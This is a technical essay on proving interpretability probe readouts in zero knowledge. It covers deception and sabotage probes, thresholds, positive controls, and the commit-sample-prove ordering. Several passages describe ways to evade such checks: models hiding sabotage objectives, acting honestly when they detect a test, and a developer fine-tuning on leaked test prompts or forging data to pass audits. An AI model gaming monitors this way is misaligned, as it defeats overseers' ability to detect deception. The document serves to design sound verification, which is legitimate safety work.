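# Choosing the inputs for a zero-knowledge interpretability check of a neural network

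## What a zero-knowledge interpretability check proves

In a zero-knowledge interpretability check, the developer of a neural network proves to an outsider the result of measuring the network's internal state on particular inputs, while keeping the network's weights (the numbers that training produced) secret. The check combines interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a fact about secret data without revealing the data.

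Suppose a developer sells a coding model, and a rival firm suspects that the model has a hidden objective of planting security flaws in the code it writes for certain customers. The developer wants to show that the objective is absent. Handing over the weights would let the rival check, but it would also give away the product. If the rival could only query the model, it would see only the code the model writes, and a model with this objective might write clean code for almost everyone. So the developer trains a detector for planned sabotage on the model's internal state, and offers to prove that the detector gives low values on a set of coding tasks. The developer is the prover and the rival is the verifier, though a state or an auditor could take the rival's place.

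Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider countries that evaluate each other's models. The main difficulties they name are confirming that the evaluation runs on the right model, keeping it secure for both sides, and making it effective. The technical aid they discuss is trusted hardware, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved, but they warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip vendor. It works well for secrecy and for confirming the model's identity, but does much less for effectiveness, which depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

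### Activations, probes and readouts

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$ to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) writes as $a_j = \phi(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i)$ for neuron $j$. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its activations at each layer and token form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. We call the vector at one agreed layer and token $h_W(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $W$ is the network's weights.

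A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from this vector. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, then adds the products and an offset $b$ to get the readout, $s(x) = u \cdot h_W(x) + b$. For example, if the activations are 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, the coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 2, and the offset is −0.3, the readout is 0.2 − 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the parties have agreed to flag inputs whose readout exceeds a threshold $\tau = 1$, this input is not flagged, but one with a readout of 1.3 would be. The readout can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active (*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, 2026).

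To build the sabotage probe, the developer might record activations while the model follows instructions to plant flaws in its code and while it writes clean code, and then fit $u$ and $b$ to tell the two apart. The rival can't do this, because $u$ and $b$ are meaningful only for this network's activations, which the rival has never seen. So the developer, who is the party under suspicion, controls how the probe is trained, unless both sides agree on a training recipe and the developer proves that it followed it.

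### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Before proving anything, the developer has to fix which model the proof is about. It publishes a commitment, a short value $C = \mathrm{Commit}(W; r)$ computed from the weights $W$ and a secret random number $r$. The commitment is binding if the developer cannot find a second set of weights that fits the same $C$, and hiding if $C$ reveals nothing about $W$. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that, in proof systems for neural networks, the developer can later open the commitment at chosen positions and show that the values there match $C$.

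Not every system hides the weights. The prover in *Sable* (2026) reopens the weight commitment in every proof and reveals pieces of the computation, so a company that used it to serve a closed model would in effect publish the model. The system as built is suitable for weights that are already public, but not for the developer and its rival.

A zero-knowledge proof concerns a public statement and a secret, which cryptographers call the witness. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows a witness that makes the statement true. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the required properties for a committed language model:

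- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can produce a proof that the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of acceptance. For their own protocol Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security, which puts that chance near one in $2^{127}$ under their assumptions.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and learns nothing else about the weights or the activations.

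The prover rewrites the network's computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime. Matrix multiplications are long sums of products, and a technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must answer with a simple polynomial that agrees with its earlier answers. A prover who started from a false total will almost certainly fail one of the checks. Non-linear functions don't fit this scheme well, so for those the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a table agreed beforehand. Together, these methods can cover a whole forward pass (one run of the network on one input).

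### The statement and its list of inputs

For the coding model, the complete statement reads as follows. There exist weights $W$ and a random number $r$, both known to the prover, that open the commitment $C$, and on each of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the probe's readout on the network with weights $W$ is at most $\tau$:

$$\exists\, W, r:\quad C = \mathrm{Commit}(W; r)\ \text{ and }\ u \cdot h_W(x_i) + b \le \tau\ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

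The network's architecture, the commitment, the probe, the threshold and the inputs are public, while the weights, $r$ and the activations are secret. The parties could choose a looser condition, such as at most two alarms among the $n$ inputs. They could also hide the probe behind its own commitment if its coefficients would reveal too much about the network.

The words "known to the prover" matter because some commitment schemes hide perfectly: for every possible $W$, some $r$ gives the same $C$, and only the difficulty of finding such an $r$ binds the prover. Under these schemes, claiming only that suitable weights exist would be nearly empty. Cryptographers therefore ask for knowledge soundness, which means that an accepted proof implies the prover holds the witness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving individual responses from commercial language models, requires knowledge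 soundness for a similar reason, since its claim concerns a computation that the provider has in its possession.

The inputs are part of the statement being proved, so replacing one coding task with another makes a different statement that needs its own proof. If the developer proves that the readout is below 1 on each of 1,000 tasks, the proof is valid even if the readout would be 3.7 on some other task, and the developer has not cheated. Soundness rules out false statements about the 1,000 tasks but guarantees nothing about any others, and a stronger proof system would not change that.

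Published definitions take the same form. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines zkCNN, an earlier proof system for image classifiers, whose soundness condition covers one named datapoint. The prover must not be able to get a prediction accepted for that datapoint if the committed model predicts something else. zkCNN also includes a proof of accuracy over a dataset but no security definition for it, so the formal guarantee of that proof is unclear. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) makes a related distinction for a different kind of system. Its prover holds a certificate that a secret system meets a specification, and the paper separates the soundness of the certificate as evidence about the system from the soundness of the proof that a valid certificate exists. For the coding model, the readouts are the certificate, and they are weak evidence that the model has no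 such objective, however good the cryptography is.

### What existing systems prove

Proofs about committed models on stated data are a few years old. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) had the provider publish the input, the model's output, a proof and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the secret weights for each test item. Anyone could then check the outputs and compute the accuracy. Alternatively, the provider could add a further proof that revealed only the accuracy and kept the individual outputs private. They ran the method on small image classifiers, a small recurrent network and a small GPT-2-style transformer.

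South and colleagues noted that a benchmark proof shows only that the provider has a model with the stated performance. To confirm that the same model answered a particular query, a customer needs another proof for that query, with the same hash. South and colleagues suggested that customers challenge the provider at random or when an output looks suspicious, and they called the choice of dataset critical. The rival in the coding example also needs proof that the checked model is the one in use, since a clean check provides little assurance if the developer deploys a different model.

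*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general system, ZkAudit. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. A user then chooses an audit function $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$ and sends it to the developer. The developer computes $F$ in private and returns the result with a proof, hashing the weights inside that proof to tie them to the earlier commitment. A probe check can be written as an audit function that runs the network on the test inputs up to the agreed layer, applies the probe and compares the readouts with the threshold. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues didn't try this. They audited image classifiers and simple recommender systems for matters such as copyright and censorship. ZkAudit discloses the architecture, and it doesn't protect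 against poisoned training data, so a model can have a valid proof of honest training and still have learned something bad from bad data.

The models have grown since then. Xia and colleagues list systems that prove a forward pass of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They also list a vendor's claim, not peer reviewed, to have done this for a model with 31 billion. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports a version of DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, with proofs for its whole computation, but acknowledges that the overhead remains heavy.

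The protocol from Liang and colleagues is closest in form to the coding check. The prover commits to the weights, the auditor then picks text sequences, and the prover proves the value of an agreed objective on them. The objective can be the model's prediction loss, a fairness gap between two groups of inputs, or a score for refusals or toxic output. All of these are computed from the network's outputs. The implementation is also less finished than the protocol. The reported proving times are sums of separate measurements of each operation on synthetic numbers, not timings of one complete proof.

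No published system seems to prove a forward pass and a probe's readout from it together. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 27 studies into proofs of training, of test metrics and of predictions. A readout from a middle layer fits none of these categories as the survey defines them. *ServeGuard* (2026) examines a model's internals, but its certificate concerns the weights of an adapter (a small add-on to a model) and involves no test inputs.

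The most similar check is LatentAudit (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), which monitors whether a language model's answer stays faithful to the documents it retrieved. The monitor averages activations over the important words of the answer, measures their distance from a vector that represents the documents, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The developer can then prove in zero knowledge that it computed the distance and the comparison correctly. To keep the proof fast, Yu and colleagues left out the forward pass, so the prover supplies the activations and nothing in the proof ties them to a run of any particular network. This is not a problem if the operator is honest, but the coding developer could pass by supplying activations from a harmless task. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* warns more generally that a commitment to activations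 does not show that they are the model's real ones, because it comes from the party under suspicion. Its protocol follows random paths from the output back to the input and checks each activation on the way against the weights and the layer below.

Closing the gap looks like a matter of engineering more than new mathematics. The prover of Liang and colleagues already commits to the activations at every layer. *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer a separate proof and a commitment to its private activations. In either design, a linear probe would add one weighted sum and one comparison, and the prover could skip the layers above the probe. This estimate of the difficulty is a guess, since nobody seems to have built such a check.

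Most full proofs cover a copy of the model in whole-number arithmetic. Song objects that the production model uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. This difference could change a probe's result when the score is near the threshold. Yu and colleagues found that rounding to 16 bits moved their score by at most about 0.04, and they lowered the threshold by a margin to compensate. Song's own design works with the production arithmetic but checks only random samples of the computation. At its default settings, it can accept a response with just under half of the computation wrong, because it is meant to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. That tolerance is far too high for a readout, which a prover could change by falsifying a few activations.

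### Correct readouts, valid probes and representative inputs

If someone builds the missing system and the coding model passes on all 1,000 tasks, the proof establishes that the developer computed the readouts correctly. It has no bearing on whether the probe measures planned sabotage or whether the 1,000 tasks represent the ones the model will be given in use, which are both empirical questions.

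How well a check detects bad cases can depend heavily on the probe. On the same medical questions and the same model, Yu and colleagues' distance rule reached an AUROC of 0.942, while a linear probe from earlier work reached 0.882. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so the linear probe ranked about one such pair in eight the wrong way round. A zero-knowledge proof of its readouts would still be as valid as a proof for the distance rule. Yu and colleagues write that their own proof layer certifies the arithmetic, and that the quality of the signal has to be tested by ordinary experiments. The sabotage probe has a harder problem because it learned from flaws that the model planted on instruction, and a hidden objective may look different inside the network from obedience to an instruction.

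Even an excellent probe gives readouts only for the inputs someone runs. If the developer picks the 1,000 tasks, it can pick tasks on which it already knows the readouts are low. If the rival picks them and the developer sees the list early, the developer can adjust the model to suit. A designer who wants to prevent both has to settle several matters, roughly in this order:

1. The claim. Which objective, which probe and threshold, and which population of inputs? "Coding tasks" could mean textbook exercises or the requests of one particular customer.
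2. The commitment. The developer has to fix the model, and the probe with it, before anyone knows the test inputs. The order commit, sample, prove comes from this requirement.
3. The draw. The inputs should come from the agreed population by a random process that neither side can steer.
4. Secrecy. Someone has to decide who sees the inputs and how much of the results, since inputs that the developer has seen are of little use for a second check, and detailed readouts can give away something about the weights.
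5. The number of inputs and the pass condition. More inputs support a stronger claim, but each needs its own costly proof, and the parties should agree on both before they see any result.

Even a well-run random draw excludes inputs outside the population named in the claim, and it will probably miss very rare inputs within that population. The suspected flaws "for certain customers" could affect either kind of input.

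## Defining the claim and the inputs it covers

The hidden objective in the coding example was narrow. A broader worry is that a model intends to deceive the people it works for, and researchers have built and tested many probes for deception. Suppose developer A sells an AI assistant for office tasks, and verifier B wants assurance that the assistant does not intend to deceive its users. No proof system can take that claim as its statement, so A and B have to replace it with a condition on readouts. They lose part of the original claim at each step of the replacement.

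### From an objective to an alarm rate

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Applying this definition to a reply requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. The paper compares the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The owner wrongly thought the dog needed the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. The equivalent test for a language model is to vary the prompt and see how the behaviour changes, so the label for one reply depends on the replies to many other prompts.

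A and B could settle for a property that is easier to label. One candidate is known falsehood, where the model states something it believes to be false. Smith and colleagues expect examples of this to be much easier to produce, but the label still depends on the model's beliefs, and it is unclear whether role play should count. Another candidate leaves beliefs out. In *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps, and a language model judge checked each report to the user against a log of what had happened. The judge labelled a report as falsification if the log contradicted an explicit claim, as concealment if the report left out a material fact that the model already knew, and as equivocation if it was evasive about a known problem. Anyone with the log can check these labels, but they no longer concern intent, so a model that wrongly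 reports success out of carelessness can get the same label as one that is trying to fool the user.

Even with a probe fitted to these labels, A cannot test every input that B cares about. "The model does not aim at X" is a claim about every prompt that anyone could write, but A can prove readouts only on a finite list. If the prompts on the list are random draws from a stated distribution $D$, they support a statement about how often prompts from $D$ raise an alarm. A can therefore hope to support, at most, the claim that the alarm rate on $D$ is below some small number $r$.

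In symbols, let $T(x)$ be the set of tokens at which the parties read the probe on input $x$, and let $h_{W,t}(x)$ be the activations at token $t$. The readout for the whole input, here the highest of the token readouts, and the alarm rate are

$$S_W(x) = \max_{t \in T(x)} \big(u \cdot h_{W,t}(x) + b\big), \qquad \rho_D(W) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[S_W(x) > \tau\big].$$

The claim is $\rho_D(W) < r$, but A proves a condition on the readouts $S_W(x_1), \dots, S_W(x_n)$. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* makes the same distinction for accuracy and fairness, between a condition that the proof checks on one dataset and the property of the underlying distribution that an auditor wants to know.

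Even an alarm rate of zero would not prove the original sentence, because the model could have the aim even if no input in $D$ leads it to act on that aim.

### Layer, tokens, threshold and pass rule

These formulas leave several choices open, including the layer, and A could use any of them to make alarms rarer. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that linear probes for deception did little better than chance in early layers, best in the middle ones and slightly worse towards the end. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared a layer a fifth of the way up a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with one two-thirds of the way up. Moving to the deeper layer raised the AUROC of a logistic probe (a linear probe fitted by logistic regression) from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies the model was instructed to tell about itself. The same move lowered it from 0.64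 to 0.31 on deliberately wrong answers to hazardous biology and hacking questions. A value below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score higher than lies. If A may pick the layer after seeing the readouts, it can pick one where the probe misses lies.

A and B also have to agree on which tokens count and how to combine their readouts. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, where the 3 tokens stating a false fact each have a readout of 2 and the other 197 each have a readout of −1. With a threshold of 1, the maximum (2) raises an alarm but the mean (−0.955) does not. Zhang and colleagues used the maximum. Moustafa and colleagues fitted their probes on single tokens but scored the mean over the reply, which can dilute a short lie. With the maximum, a long reply has more chances to cross the threshold by accident, so the parties should cap the reply's length.

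A higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more deceptions. Zhang and colleagues read their probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and its AUROC for falsification was 0.979. They set thresholds using neutral turns, which contained nothing to detect. When 1% of neutral turns exceeded the threshold, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a falsified report. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Those false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detections are per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would be about 15% per run. A and B should count false alarms and detections in the same unit, which for them is one prompt with its reply.

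A pass rule of "no alarms" requires a very strict threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per prompt, an honest model would raise about 30 alarms on 3,000 prompts and fail. For an honest model to pass nine times in ten, the rate has to be near 1 in 30,000. At that threshold, a probe like Zhang and colleagues' would catch no more deception than it did at 1%, and probably less. The parties could instead keep the 1% threshold and allow up to 45 alarms, but then a model could pass with 15 real deceptions on top of the 30 expected false alarms. We keep the strict rule here because it is simple.

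With these choices made, the example is as follows:

- Prompts: each contains the record of an office task that the assistant has carried out and a message from the user asking how it went. In half of them something went wrong that the user would not like to hear. A generator that both parties have agreed on produces the prompts, and its output defines $D$.
- Replies: the committed model answers in up to 200 tokens, always choosing the likeliest next token.
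- Probe: a linear probe at layer 40 of 60, fitted to tell accurate reports from reports that contradict the record.
- Readout: the highest token readout in the reply.
- Threshold: a value $\tau$ that about 1 in 30,000 honest replies exceeds.
- Pass rule: after A has committed to the model, the parties draw 3,000 prompts, and A passes if it proves that none of them raises an alarm.
- Claim: fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts from $D$ raise an alarm, which 3,000 clean draws support at about 95% confidence.

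### Who supplies the prompts

The example uses an agreed generator, but the prompts could also come from A, from B or from a public benchmark. The parties can bias the result in different ways depending on the source.

| Source of prompts | How A can bias it | How B can bias it |
|---|---|---|
| A's own data | Pick prompts on which the readouts are already low | Hardly at all |
| B's data | Train on prompts that leak before the check | Pick prompts likely to raise false alarms |
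| Public benchmark | Train on the benchmark, or argue for an easy one | Argue for a benchmark that suits A badly |
| Agreed generator | Train on its output, or argue awkward cases out of it | Argue contrived cases into it |

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lets a provider prove in zero knowledge that a classifier, such as one for loan decisions, gives positive outcomes to two groups at nearly equal rates. The provider first shows this on a calibration dataset, which it chooses itself in the standard version. It could therefore select or alter the data to make an unfair model look fair, which Franzese and colleagues call data-fixing. They note that the protocol could easily let the verifier supply the data as a defence, but they decided against this because collecting data takes time and money, and because a dishonest verifier could submit rigged data of its own.

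To compensate, the paper adds a later audit on real client queries. For each query, the client and provider sign what they exchange, and the client sends the verifier a hash of the query and answer. The provider later proves that the gap between the groups over all recorded queries is below the agreed limit. For $\nu$ randomly chosen queries from each group, it also proves that the certified model produced the answer and that the record matches the client's hash. If the provider has cheated on enough queries to shift the measured gap by $\epsilon$, the audit catches it with probability at least $1 - (1 - \epsilon/2)^\nu$. With 3,800 queries from each group, a provider that shifts the gap by one percentage point escapes with a probability of at most about 5 in a billion. (The paper also gives this figure for 1,000 queries per group, but the formula gives 0.7% there.) Rigging the calibration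 data therefore gains the provider little, because the audit will reveal the gap on client queries.

This remedy suits A and B less well. It works only once the model is in use, so the first clients bear the risk. Franzese and colleagues also assume that neither provider nor verifier can create fake clients. Without that assumption, A could fill the record with harmless queries. Their audit computes the gap from answers that clients have seen, but no client sees a readout. If A and B sampled prompts from deployment logs, A would have to prove the readout for every sampled prompt.

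Their objection to verifier-supplied data, however, is stronger here than it was for fairness. B may be A's rival, and since the pass rule allows no alarms, B could make A fail with a single prompt that triggers a false alarm. A request to write dialogue for a swindler might trigger one.

A public benchmark stops either party from choosing individual prompts, but A can train on it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* reviews nine certification schemes and counts three accuracy schemes as conditionally vulnerable because their designers envisage using public datasets. In tests of deception, a model may also be honest only because it recognises that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues showed four Google models system prompts from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, and three of the models judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked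 who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

An agreed generator is a program, negotiated by A and B, that turns a random number into a prompt. It defines $D$ exactly, and B can rerun it to confirm that a prompt is genuine. Recent studies suggest what the program could contain. Each scenario in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception probes, has a situation, a note of the true facts, a role for the user and an opening question. Zhang and colleagues made 477 variants of 257 tasks from an existing benchmark by adding pressures such as an order from a superior or a corrupted file. If a language model fills in the details, the parties also have to fix its weights and settings. With a generator, the parties argue over rules instead of prompts, and any case the rules leave out has probability zero under $D$. A can also produce as many practice prompts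 as it likes, so its model could learn to be honest only on prompts from this generator.

### Separate data for fitting, calibrating and testing

The check needs data for fitting the probe, setting the threshold and running the test, and the parties should use different prompts for each. If A already has the readouts on the 3,000 test prompts and the highest is 3.7, A can set the threshold at 3.8 and pass whatever its model is like. Reusing the fitting data to set the threshold is a less obvious problem. A probe separates the examples it learned from better than new ones, so a threshold that looks ideal on those examples will give more false alarms and more misses later. Near-duplicates cause the same problem. If someone split Zhang and colleagues' 477 variants at random, versions of the same task would end up on both sides of the split. The parties should instead split the data by original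 task or, if a generator produced the prompts, by template.

A has to do the fitting, as in the coding example. Boxo and colleagues found many separate directions in activation space that encode deception, from about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model to nearly 100 in larger ones. A may therefore have many plausible probes and could choose the one that makes its model look best. An agreed recipe would limit this choice, and a simple recipe would also make it easy to prove that A had followed it. The mass-mean probe, one of those that Moustafa and colleagues tested, sets $u$ to the average activation on deceptive examples minus the average on truthful ones, so A would need to prove only forward passes, sums and a subtraction. But this simple probe may detect lies less well. Across their tests, which used different kinds of lie from the training data, it had an average AUROC of 0.41, against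 0.47 for logistic regression, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

B can supervise the threshold less closely. If A sets it too low, honest replies raise alarms and A fails its own check, so A has a strong incentive to measure false alarms carefully, on its own data and at its own expense. B only has to check that the threshold isn't too high, which it can do by testing what the probe catches.

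### Positive controls

A probe whose coefficients are all zero raises no alarms on any model, provided $\tau$ is above the offset. Nor does a probe with a threshold out of reach. To rule out such dead probes, B needs positive controls, meaning inputs on which the probe should fire. With the same committed weights, probe and threshold, A would prove that at least $k$ of $m$ controls $c_1, \dots, c_m$ raise an alarm:

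$$\#\{\, j : S_W(c_j) > \tau \,\} \ge k.$$

Each control should have an honest counterpart on the same subject, which the probe should not flag. Otherwise a probe that reacts to topic or tone would pass.

Building controls requires getting the model to lie, which *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports is difficult with a model that has not been trained to deceive. Its method adds an instruction to deceive to the system message while the model writes, and leaves it out when a judge labels the reply. Between 27% and 29% of the deceptive replies came without this instruction. The deceptive replies were also shorter on average than the truthful ones, so a probe could learn to detect length instead of deception.

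*Telling FIBS* describes a way to get a model to lie without instructing it to. One language model plays a liar through several exchanges with a user, for example about a battery lab's test results. The model under study then receives the transcript without the liar's instructions, so its own earlier turns appear to be a liar's, and it continues to lie when the user asks a pointed yes-or-no question. For the honest counterpart, a second persona states what the records show. Zhang and colleagues pair each task that applies pressure with a version that doesn't.

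An accurate probe might not fire on some controls. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in character and added stage directions about its posture and gaze, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to fool anyone. They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise, which suggests to them that the prompt had changed what the model believed. A model that believes it is Qwen isn't lying when it says so. If the probe doesn't fire on a control like these, B can't tell whether the probe is broken or correct.

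Controls also have to match the kind of deception in the claim. At the deeper layer, Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe caught 99% of the instructed lies about the model itself, but only 10% of denials by models trained to keep a user's gender secret and almost none of the false denials of hazardous knowledge. A verifier who used only instructed lies as controls would have thought the probe excellent. Even on those lies, the probe's AUROC of 0.84 implies that it flagged at least about one honest reply in seven at the same threshold, or several hundred in a test of 3,000. Zhang and colleagues' results also cover mostly one kind of deception. Of their 39 deceptive runs, 37 involved falsification, so the results provide almost no evidence about concealment.

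How much deception the alarm rate rules out depends on $s$, the share of deceptive replies that the probe catches. If a share $p$ of the prompts in $D$ leads to deceptive replies, the alarm rate is at least $s \cdot p$, so an alarm rate below $r$ implies only that $p < r/s$. With $r$ at 0.1% and $s$ at 18.9%, as for Zhang and colleagues' probe at its strictest threshold, A's model could deceive users on about 0.5% of prompts and still satisfy the claim. A's threshold is stricter, so the true limit is probably higher. This estimate also assumes that real deceptions are as easy to catch as the controls, which nobody can check without examples of real deceptions.

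The less often A's model lies, the harder it is to test its probe. Zhang and colleagues' judge found no deception in the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs on which it reached a verdict, compared with 114 deceptive runs out of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If A's model resembles Claude Opus 5 in this respect, B will find few cases of it lying spontaneously. A could fine-tune a copy to lie, but the copy's weights would differ from those of the committed model. B may therefore have to test the probe on lies that someone else wrote.

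### Fixed transcripts and the model's own replies

A network can process a lie that it did not tell. Zhang and colleagues replayed runs by Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied their probe to GLM's activations. The probe therefore detects something in how GLM represents another model's misleading report, and it might not detect when GLM itself is misleading someone. Smith and colleagues similarly note that a detector of known falsehoods might flag a sentence that an experimenter forces a model to output, even though the model does not believe it.

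Fixed transcripts are convenient, though, because B can write and label them in advance and use the same ones for every model. They also fit existing protocols, such as the one from Liang and colleagues, and the proof can stop at the probe's layer.

The persona data in *Telling FIBS* contain both kinds of text. In 3,101 rows, a model wrote the final answer in response to exactly the transcript in the dataset. In another 4,311 rows, a model wrote the answer under an added instruction to lie or to tell the truth, which the stored transcript omits. B could use the same design for its controls. If the probe detected the inserted lies but did not detect the model's own, B would have reason to think that the probe responds to false text rather than to an intent to deceive.

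For the 3,000 test prompts, A's model has to write the replies itself, because the claim is about what this model does. A must also prove that each reply is the one the committed model gives, so that A can't substitute a harmless one. A can do this with a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply, rather than proving the generation token by token. The pass produces the network's predictions at every position, and A proves that each token of the reply was the most likely one at its position. This makes the proof larger, because it has to cover all 60 layers up to the output instead of only the first 40.

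Always choosing the most likely token also hides lies the model tells only some of the time. In the system of Franzese and colleagues, the client and the provider jointly generate the random bits that the classifier uses. A and B could do the same and sample each reply at the settings real users get. The replies to the test prompts can stay secret, since the pass rule uses only the readouts. But B has to see the replies to the controls, because someone must judge whether they are deceptive.

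## Fixing the model before the inputs are known

Suppose A's assistant raises alarms on 2% of the prompts from the agreed generator, or about 60 of the 3,000 test prompts. If A learns which prompts B will use before committing to a model, it can compute the readouts, find the 60 alarms and fine-tune the model until they stop. It then commits to the new weights and proves that none of the 3,000 prompts raises an alarm. The proof is valid, but B still doesn't know the alarm rate on other prompts. The fine-tuning may have made the model more honest in general or changed only its replies to those 60 prompts.

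### Passing a test known in advance

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the problem as a game. An auditor draws an audit dataset from a distribution and shows it to the provider, which then produces a model. The provider wins if the model meets the condition on the audit dataset, fails it on the distribution, and does whatever the provider wanted. Their running example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims and has to pass an audit of its model's accuracy.

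The provider wins by forging training data around the audit points it has seen. A model trained on this data learns the correct answers at those points and different answers everywhere else. A proof of honest training doesn't help, because the provider did train honestly on the forged data. For decision trees, which sort each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, Luck and colleagues prove that the model can be perfect on the audit set and still deny every claim that isn't almost identical to an audit point.

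They tried the attack on six public datasets of tabular records about subjects such as employment and credit. They set aside 30% of each dataset to represent deployment and 1,000 records as the audit set (500 for one small dataset), and averaged the results over ten runs. In their main result, a model had over 99% accuracy on the audit set and under 30% on fresh records from the same distribution. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the model was deliberately wrong. Another result would be more useful to the insurer: on the employment data, a model's denial rate stayed near the honest level on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh records, where its accuracy was still about 60%. In the fairness audits, the gap between men's and women's outcomes was near zero on the audit set and near its maximum of 1 elsewhere.

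Decision trees memorise their training data easily, so these results may overstate the danger for other models. The attack also worked on three datasets with XGBoost, which combines hundreds of trees. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Luck and colleagues used a shallow network with very wide layers to encourage memorisation. On the employment data, it averaged 88.82% on the audit set and 69.83% on held-out records. This 19-point gap is much smaller than the 70-point gap in their headline result. They didn't test language models. But A's task would be easier than these attackers' in one respect, because A needs to change its model's behaviour on only about 60 prompts.

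They also report that the attack works when the provider knows only a small part of the audit set. But in their experiments, a single parameter set both how many audit points the provider exploited and how much of the other training data it corrupted, so it is hard to isolate the effect of partial knowledge. If A had seen 1,000 of the 3,000 prompts, the other 2,000 would still be a fair test of its model, though a smaller one.

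Luck and colleagues tried to detect forged training data by comparing it with the audit set. They used Welch's t-test, which checks whether two samples have the same average, and Levene's test, which does the same for variance. Neither detected the forgery, because the provider can pad the forged data until its averages and variances match those of the audit set. The forged data even matched the audit set better than honest data did. For the ages of one group in the employment data, the t statistic, which is zero when the averages are equal, was 0.003 for forged data and 0.65 for honest data. An auditor could treat such a close match as suspicious, but the provider could then aim for a looser one. The paper proves that padding defeats a broad family of tests, those that depend on the overall shape of the data and barely respond to any single record. Whether some other test would work is an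 open question.

Of the nine published certification schemes in the study, six were at least partly vulnerable. Three are the accuracy schemes whose designers envisage public datasets. A fourth proves the fairness of a decision tree on training data that the provider supplies, and a fifth lets the provider generate the synthetic data on which the auditor measures fairness. The sixth proves differentially private training, which adds noise to protect the people in the data. It needs no audit set, but the provider can defeat it by forging records that break the assumptions behind the privacy calculation. Nicolas Papernot, one of the study's authors, co-wrote two of the six schemes, so the criticism covers his own work as well as that of rivals. Newer schemes can share the weakness. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proves claims about a secret model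 relative to a committed training dataset, and its threat model excludes providers that forge the dataset.

### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* is to make the provider choose its model before it knows the audit data. The protocol, called commit-sample-prove, has three steps:

1. The prover computes a commitment to its model and sends it to the verifier.
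2. The verifier draws $n$ inputs independently from the agreed distribution $D$ and sends them to the prover.
3. The prover proves in zero knowledge that the model inside the commitment meets the pass condition on those inputs.

If the proof is valid, the verifier accepts, and the commitment then identifies the certified model. The third step can use any suitable proof system, so fixing several of the vulnerable schemes would only require changing the order of events.

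A few earlier designs also fix the model before revealing the inputs. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), the provider commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit into escrow. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it fails or refuses to prove the required accuracy. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that ZkAudit uses a similar order. The deposit discourages a prover from stopping when it dislikes the inputs, which no proof can prevent. B should count a refusal by A as a failed check.

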